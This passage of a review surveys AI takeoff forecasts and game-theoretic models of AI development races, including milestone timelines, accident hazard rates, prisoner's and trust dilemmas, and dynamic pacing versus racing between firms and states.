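Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, suspects that the model still omits some steps that have to happen in sequence. To allow for them, Halstead gives each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. This rule cuts the model's probability of a takeoff shorter than six months by a quarter. Both numbers are judgements, but including them is better than treating the list of known steps as complete.

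### The AI 2027 takeoff as a chain of milestones

The original AI 2027 takeoff forecast has fewer, larger steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stays fixed. Three milestones follow. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher. The third is artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

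For each gap, they estimate how long people would need to cross it without AI help. They then estimate how many times faster AI makes algorithmic progress at each milestone. A simulation combines the two sets of estimates.

| Stage | Human-only time (median) | Speed multiplier | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
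| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

If the multiplier rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as AI crosses a gap of G human-only years, the calendar time is

G × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the second stage, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years, and for the third, 0.16 years, both in line with the simulation. The last stage needs 24 times as much human work as the first but takes about half as long. Together the stages need 118 years of human work, which would take almost 24 years if the multiplier stayed at 5.

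The three median calendar times add up to about nine months, while the median for the whole chain is about a year. Medians of skewed distributions generally don't add up to the median of the total, and one very slow stage can delay the whole chain. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Most of the inputs are guesses. For the 19-year gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI matches the company's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research and its best researcher after 5 more. Total research grows by a factor of 1.5 between the two. They define the next jump as twice as large, so research must grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years' worth to almost 34, a gap of about 19 years. If the earlier gap had been 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years.

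The multipliers are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but estimate that research as a whole becomes only five times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They calculated the fivefold figure by multiplying guesses about separate benefits, such as smaller experiments and less wasted compute. Extending this method to the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high.

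Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so the final estimate was 25. These methods drew on small surveys, including one of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Both also included the same estimate that making every researcher as good as the best one would speed up progress 2.5 times, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation left out uncertainty about the multipliers, so even its very wide range of dates is too narrow.

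FutureSearch's forecasters expected the first two stages to take 0.55 years and 1 year, roughly two to three times as long. The AI Futures Model replaced the hand-set gaps in December 2025. With Lifland's settings, its median run took five years to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also tried a much cruder revision in February 2026. They stretched the scenario's timetable to match the 65% pace of progress they had measured, which moved takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. This assumes the pace of ordinary progress in 2025 is evidence of how long stages that nobody has yet observed will last.

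The November 2026 revision returned the first stage to near its original date. One simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, compared with July 2027 in the original forecast. The extrapolation uses data from a period when people still did much of the research, so it is weak evidence on whether the 19-year and 95-year gaps were reasonable.

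### Accidents as random arrivals

A discrete-event model can also include accidents. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate h, with each accident independent of the others. The chance of no accident by time t is then

exp(−ht)

If a major accident happens once every five years on average, the accident rate h is 0.2 per year. Over five years, there is a 37% chance of no accident, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Public anger and regulation could develop very differently in each case, and an average rate can't show these differences.

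The modeller also has to decide whether the hazard applies per year or per generation of AI. If each of ten generations has a 2% chance of causing an accident, the total risk is about 18% whether the ten generations take ten years or one. If the hazard is 2% per year, the risk is 18% over ten years but only 2% over one. A per-year hazard therefore makes a fast takeoff look much safer just because it ends sooner. A per-generation hazard seems more sensible for accidents caused by releasing insufficiently tested systems.

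Accidents may also cluster, for example because several companies use the same flawed software. Suppose a group of four accidents occurs every 20 years on average. The long-run rate is still one accident every five years, but the chance of five years without an accident rises from 37% to 78%. A clean record is then much weaker evidence of safety, and a first accident is a reason to expect more soon.

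OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again in September. If pauses occurred independently, about once a year on average, a second would follow within two months of the first only 15% of the time. Two pauses can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason to test a version of the model in which one pause makes another more likely. This could happen if a company that has just found a problem looks harder for others.

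A pause can also delay work for longer than it lasts. A two-week stoppage reduces a year's working time by about 4%. In the cluster example at 90% load, however, 1.8 new experiments arrive on average during those two weeks, and the cluster can then reduce the backlog by only 0.1 experiments a week. Clearing it takes about 18 weeks, compared with two weeks at 50% load.

Stoppages could even limit takeoff. Suppose each generation of AI has a 10% chance of causing a problem that stops work for a month. This adds three days on average, which hardly matters when a generation takes six months. If AI cut the rest of the loop to one day, stoppages would take up most of the time. As long as the chance and length of a stoppage stayed the same, the generation times would add up to infinity and, by Ord's theorem, growth could not be singular. This limit depends on companies continuing to stop when something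 goes wrong, which is hardest to count on when they are racing.

### When the workflow changes

An event model needs a list of steps, and AI may change which steps are needed. In a fixed workflow, if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can never become more than ten times as fast. Some critics of fast takeoff argue from this limit, which is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with much better judgement could choose more informative experiments, so that research needs fewer of them. Progress could then more than double in speed, even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and never got faster.

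They also expect companies to reorganise their queues. A company might normally give its most important project only 20% of its compute, because any more would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, the company could give that project all the compute for a while and make it go about five times as fast. A simulation with fixed shares of compute would not show this speedup.

Another problem is estimating how long steps take in a model with thousands of experiments, even though such a model looks more realistic than Kwa's two equations. Each kind of step needs a distribution of durations, and companies publish few of the records that would supply one. Modellers can choose distributions that reproduce past progress, but many combinations would do this and then give different predictions once AI shortened some steps and left others alone.

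Leaving out a step that every improvement has to pass through makes progress look faster, as it did when the AI Futures Model ignored retraining, while leaving out a shortcut makes progress look slower. Modellers who work from a diagram of today's research process will more easily notice a missing step than a shortcut nobody has invented yet.

Better records would at least make the durations easier to estimate. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Successive reports would show whether generation times were getting shorter and whether they were approaching a minimum.

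## Race models in which each developer decides once

Stopping work after an accident makes AI safer only if companies actually stop, and a company may continue if it expects its rivals to continue. Game-theoretic models derive that choice from what the companies want and what they expect each other to do.

A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their possible actions, what each knows when choosing, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. It also needs a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations count as predictions. The usual choice is equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own action. In the simplest race models, each player chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. Many arguments about whether an AI race is inevitable rely on models this simple.

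### One payoff, two dilemmas

The table shows the payoffs to one of two states, and the rival's payoffs mirror them. The first version takes its numbers from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to represent the usual case for racing. In this version, a state that races alone gets 4. The second version changes only that payoff, to 2.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
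|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 (first version) or 2 (second version) | 2 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, so both states race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back.

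In the second version, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races, so both holding back and both racing are equilibria. This type of coordination game is called a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back yields an average payoff of 3p and racing yields 2, so a state should hold back only if p is above two thirds.

Suppose new evidence shows that a race between both states is more dangerous than they thought, and its payoff falls from 2 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is still each state's best choice, because 1 is more than 0. In the trust dilemma, the required trust falls from two thirds to a half. Warnings about a mutual race can therefore help states in a trust dilemma, but they don't change the choice in a prisoner's dilemma unless mutual racing becomes worse than being the only one to hold back.

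### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between racing and holding back with a continuous choice of safety level. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

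A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Since dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, capability matters more than risk-taking when µ is large.

With two teams, the equilibrium takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same s and each wins half the time. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and now runs an extra risk. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

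s = µ/(2e), so the disaster risk is 1 − µ/(2e)

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. The more capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/µ. If safety rises with capability at rate s′, lowering safety by ε lets a team overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. The gain matches the cost when se/(1 − s′) = x, which gives

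s = x/(1 + e), so the average risk is 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e))

Finally, suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the weaker team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ. Letting the leader win earns it s(1 − e). It gives up if Δ is at least se, so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e. The average lead is µ/3, and

the average risk is 1 − µ/(3e)

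These formulas apply when µ is small enough that safety stays below 1. The table also covers larger values of µ, where some or all teams take full precautions.

| Enmity e | Importance of capability µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
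| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest. Each has an even chance of winning anyway, so it has a lot to lose by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it is unlikely to win safely. When µ is large, a dangerous outcome under private information requires both teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ². Under public information, it only requires the teams to be close in capability, and that probability falls as 1/µ. Learning about a rival can therefore raise the risk, as in the second and fourth rows. In the third row it lowers the risk, because moderately hostile teams have less reason to cut corners when they can see a clear gap between them.

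Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With e = 1, µ = 2 and no information, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. The exception is when teams have private information and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and choosing technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which might lower the risk in some races but would also make agreements harder to reach. They justified the no-information case by arguing that in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI was to build, so teams were in effect ignorant of their own ability. It is hard to believe that companies that constantly test their own models are this ignorant. For these companies,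 the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Which of those two cases is safer depends on e and µ, and nobody has measured either.

### How luck changes the value of information

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, which has two states, state i wins with probability

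1 / (1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If a state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety a little greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public information about capabilities makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are nearly level and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless decisiveness is high. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information until m reaches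 about 6, and more dangerous above that.

This happens because luck makes nearly level rivals much more careful. They stand to gain most from a small extra sacrifice of safety, and luck makes that sacrifice less certain to win the race. Under private information, the main danger comes from weak states, whose behaviour luck changes much less. Teams that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

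The model also relaxes the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, which is doubtful for AI because a losing developer may run dangerous tests too. If the two states' precautions contribute equally to overall safety and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety level in the no-information case falls to 55% of what it would otherwise be, unless it was already at or near the maximum. The level falls because each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only half of overall safety.

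Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. In their account, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival and set off a hurried space race. Soviet boasts about missile production led the United States to believe it was far behind and to build quickly. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile case fits the model poorly because players in the model are uncertain but not misinformed, whereas American estimates were badly wrong. Cases chosen to illustrate each combination also can't show how often the theory fails.

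The results are evidence against a general rule for AI policy that more transparency about capabilities is safer, or that more secrecy is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when firms can respond to each other over time.

### Why firms might race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

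They identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose five equal firms are racing. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The winner's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects 0.2 × 50 − 75 = −65. If it withdraws and the others continue, it expects −75. The firm therefore stays in, because it faces the same expected loss of 75 from catastrophe either way.

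The example assumes that withdrawing changes neither the risk nor the other firms' behaviour. That is more plausible with twenty firms than with two. With fewer firms, each has more influence on the overall risk and more reason to take the catastrophe into account.

Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. With many firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power would delay AGI in both cases, but with few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous when it came. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size. That depends partly on the probability of a catastrophe, which is one of the most disputed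 numbers in the field.

The model could explain why company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it. Each would prefer a slower race but can't slow the others by stopping alone, so a rule that binds everyone may suit them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to a slower pace. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond to a believable commitment by slowing down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect.

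*The Suicide Region* (2025) likewise concludes that the race can stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Ordinary liability would not be enough, because nobody can collect damages from a firm that the disaster has destroyed. The firm would have to pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

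### Which game are states in?

The usual argument for racing between states is that the first to build superhuman AI could dominate the rest, so stopping alone would be reckless, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that states are instead in a trust dilemma. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a race maximises threats such as loss of control and war between great powers, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. This conclusion depends on racing having a low payoff even for a state whose rival holds back. If that state could expect a safe and unchallenged victory, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

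Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma one at a time. They first lower the payoff to mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research, legislation and arms control. Racing is still dominant. They then lower the payoff to racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the others. A lead of one generation of AI may be too small for that, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. An intelligence explosion might give one state a much larger lead, but it would also make that state more likely to lose control of its AI.

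Racing alone and mutual restraint are now both worth 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But a state that is certain of its rival's restraint has no preference, and a state with any doubt should still race, because if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. The case for restraint therefore needs a further argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of the payoffs. They also argue that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That may well be true, but it can't happen in a game where both sides choose once without seeing the other's choice.

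RAND contrasts two views of how long economic leadership in AGI would last. In one, rivals imitate and invest until the leader's early advantage wears away, as with past technologies. In the other, AGI differs from past technologies in ways that could make the leader's dominance permanent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report also from RAND, built a model that is meant to be neutral between the two sides. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

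(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the rival doesn't. As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. A cost of 10 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a cost of 15 gives them a trust dilemma.

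The authors expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. They base this on the view that governments currently value coming first more than they fear c, but the inequality can't show whether that is true.

A less visible assumption is that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Under this assumption, a country adds no danger by accelerating when its rival already is, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium, however bad the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

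They also consider countries that choose a pace once and keep to it while AGI may arrive in any round. Until then, a country earns C per round if both go slowly, and F per round if it alone accelerates. If p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example with a cost of 10, the bracket equals 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, going slowly needs to earn only 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone, but if the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 2 more. A government that comes to expect AGI soon has a stronger reason to accelerate, even if its view of the prize and the danger stays the same.

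### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worse than a rival's success when enmity is below 1 and equally bad when enmity is 1. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe, C, exceed the value of winning safely, which they set at 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than even the worst defeat. A stable pause depends on this in every case in the table below.

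In this model, each state either races or pauses, and pausing carries no risk of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, catastrophe follows with 15% probability, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing gives a state a head start over a rival that pauses. The outcome also depends on the winner's advantage W, the technological uncertainty σ, and how far ahead one state is. The table uses the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

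| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma. Above the second, each pauses even if the other doesn't. Abraham and colleagues' game has no equivalent of this third region. Roussel and colleagues produce it by making the danger depend only on the winner's safety, so a state that joins a race and wins creates a risk it could have avoided by holding back.

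If one state is ahead, the result can be that only one state pauses. In the first row with C at 2, equal states face a trust dilemma, but if one has a lead of 0.2, it pauses while the other races. The weaker state finds the risk worth taking because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The model's definition of a "moratorium" makes pausing attractive. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and the model applies no penalty for the delay. A real moratorium might postpone the benefits for decades and leave some of the risk in place. Including either effect would raise the thresholds. The thresholds also depend on the 15% figure, partly because it sets how much speed a racing state gains as well. At 5%, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

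Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the new national safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. These show growing concern, but they don't show that governments consider a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Martin and Kelly (2026) nonetheless argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

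### What a single decision leaves out

In these games, a state that starts behind can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work before the race is decided, and nobody learns from a near miss that the danger is greater than they thought. Nobody can retaliate against a state that breaks an agreement, and inspections would be useless because neither side could act on the findings. Many of the policies these authors recommend, including verification, sanctions and deterrence, work through responses that their one-decision games leave out.

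One-decision models can also fail to give a prediction because they can have more than one equilibrium. In the top row of the moratorium table, where C is 2, a mutual pause with no risk of catastrophe and a mutual race with a 15% risk are both equilibria. Monte Carlo sampling over C, W and σ would not resolve this, because the ambiguity remains after every parameter has a value. The modeller would need a further rule for choosing between equilibria, and the forecast could depend on that rule.

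One possible rule is that players choose the equilibrium that is better for both, which here is the pause. Another is that each player considers how likely its rival must be to pause before pausing is worth the risk. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause, so a cautious government would probably race. At C = 5, the threshold is 20%, and the same government would probably pause. Equilibrium theory alone gives no reason to prefer either rule, so experiments are needed to find out how real players choose.

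## Race models in which developers respond over time

Rivals in a real race can watch each other and adjust what they do. A system dynamics model represents this with a fixed rule for how each side reacts to the other, while in a dynamic game each side plans ahead and allows for how the other will respond. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a threat has any effect.

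### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Richardson developed the classic reaction model after studying the causes of the world wars. It has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + h₁

dy/dt = lx − by + h₂

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and a and b measure how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constants h₁ and h₂ represent hostility, which makes a country arm even against an unarmed rival. The two levels settle down if ab is greater than kl and grow without limit if kl is greater.

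Suppose two AI companies' spending follows these equations, with a and b at 0.5 per year and both hostility terms at 2. If k and l are both 0.3, each company's spending settles at 2/(0.5 − 0.3) = 10. If they are 0.4, it settles at 20, and if they are 0.6, it keeps growing.

Slow reactions can also destabilise the race. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculate the longest delay that a stable race can tolerate. With k and l at 0.3, this limit is about two years, and an earlier result that they correct put it three times as high. They conclude that beyond the limit, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That conclusion depends on each country also reacting late to its own costs. If only the reaction to the rival is late, a race with ab greater than kl stays stable no matter how long the delay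 is.

Richardson believed that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", so his equations leave out any thought about the future. Suppose each company threatens to race permanently if the other speeds up. In Richardson's model, these threats have no effect because neither company's spending has changed yet. In a dynamic game, the same threats can keep both companies slow without either company carrying them out.

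### When pacing beats racing

In the game that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, safety advances at a fixed speed g, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety. At each moment, firm i earns

profit = exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

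Racing means both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with safety both move at speed g, so they never get ahead of safety. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and wait for it.

Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk. Per unit of current profit, the future is worth

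1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β. A constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Comparing the two, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. In the full model, the hazard can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. The condition then applies with the effective hazard in place of λ.

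If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, the firms would accept a disaster risk of almost 5% a year in exchange for profits growing about 10% a year instead of 5%. AI companies have been growing much faster. If joint racing doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69 and the cutoff about 0.35, which is a 29% chance of disaster within a year. The model requires r to exceed α − β, so it can represent such rapid growth only if the firms care very little about later years.

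### Three regions

A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing is an equilibrium. The table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with g still at 0.5.

| Effective hazard per year | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

Below 0.05, a firm will race whatever its rival promises. Racing alone carries the same risk as a joint race, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. The firm also earns at least as much as in a joint race, because its rival can't be further ahead than if it had raced too.

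The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the risk for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This loss is larger than under joint pacing, where the rival also slows and the leader regains (1 − g)β. A firm therefore needs to see more danger to slow down alone than to slow down with its rival.

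Between the cutoffs, the firms face a dynamic trust dilemma. Both would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. Richardson's equations have no equivalent of this region, because their coefficients and starting levels fully determine what happens.

Pacing also has to start early enough, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with them. With a constant hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.15, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing, even though both would have done better by pacing from the start.

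### Why faster safety research may not end the race

When safety progress is faster, firms give up less by pacing, because they can advance more quickly without risk, but racing also becomes less dangerous. The table shows both effects if the hazard rises by 0.01 per year for each unit of capability beyond the safety threshold, with the other values unchanged.

| Speed of safety, g | Effective hazard | Pacing is an equilibrium at or above | Racing is an equilibrium at or below |
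|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.0019 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

At 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. At 0.9, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both remain equilibria at 0.99, because racing firms barely get ahead of safety and so the effective hazard falls along with the cutoffs. Better safety research makes cooperation possible here, but the firms still have to agree to it.

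This result depends on how the hazard changes as systems move further beyond the safety threshold. If all systems beyond the threshold were equally dangerous, the effective hazard would stay constant while the upper cutoff fell towards zero, so fast enough safety progress would remove the racing equilibrium. Nobody has measured how the hazard changes in practice.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a firm can see its rival's newest capabilities. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g) units for every year of the lag, and keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing. With a two-year lag and the values above, the cheating firm's profit is 22% higher than if its rival had kept level.

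With constant hazards, the longest lag that still allows pacing rises from about one year at a hazard of 0.06 to almost six years at 0.1. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because secretly racing isn't worth the risk. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

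Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators monitor their internal progress. They assume that unreleased systems pose no risk, so their model leaves out accidents inside companies, which would be another reason for monitoring.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because nearly level rivals cut safety sharply when they learn how close they are. The results differ because of what players can do with the information. In a one-decision model, a player learns its rival's fixed capability before choosing, but can't react to the rival's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm learns how its rival is behaving and can respond. The firms also know from the start that they are level, so they don't learn this through transparency.

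Both effects could occur in the same industry. An evaluator who reports only whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit would expose cheating but reveal less about who is ahead. Publishing detailed capability scores would reveal both cheating and who is ahead.

### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a worse risk eventually makes firms slow down. David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in a model first released in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who can each deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I and works safely with probability π. If it works, the leader gets a prize V and the follower gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer a catastrophe of size D. Their payoffs are

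leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Each player therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because players in it rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The table uses I = 10 and π = 0.8.

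| Size of the catastrophe, D | Players prefer to lead if V is above | Leading has positive value if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

A larger catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, because deploying first seems to protect everyone.

The cancellation assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and just as dangerously. If waiting instead has a 10% chance of leading both to hold back, an outcome worth zero to each, then with D at 1,000 the threshold for deploying first rises from 12.5 to 37.5. The threshold also now increases with D, so the size of the catastrophe affects the decision even when a player has only slight influence over its rival.

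Tan treats AGI as an asset whose value fluctuates, as in real-options theory, which studies when it is better to delay an investment that can't be undone. But Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, and acknowledges that the fluctuations don't affect the thresholds. Although the model runs in continuous time, its central argument is therefore close to a game with one decision.

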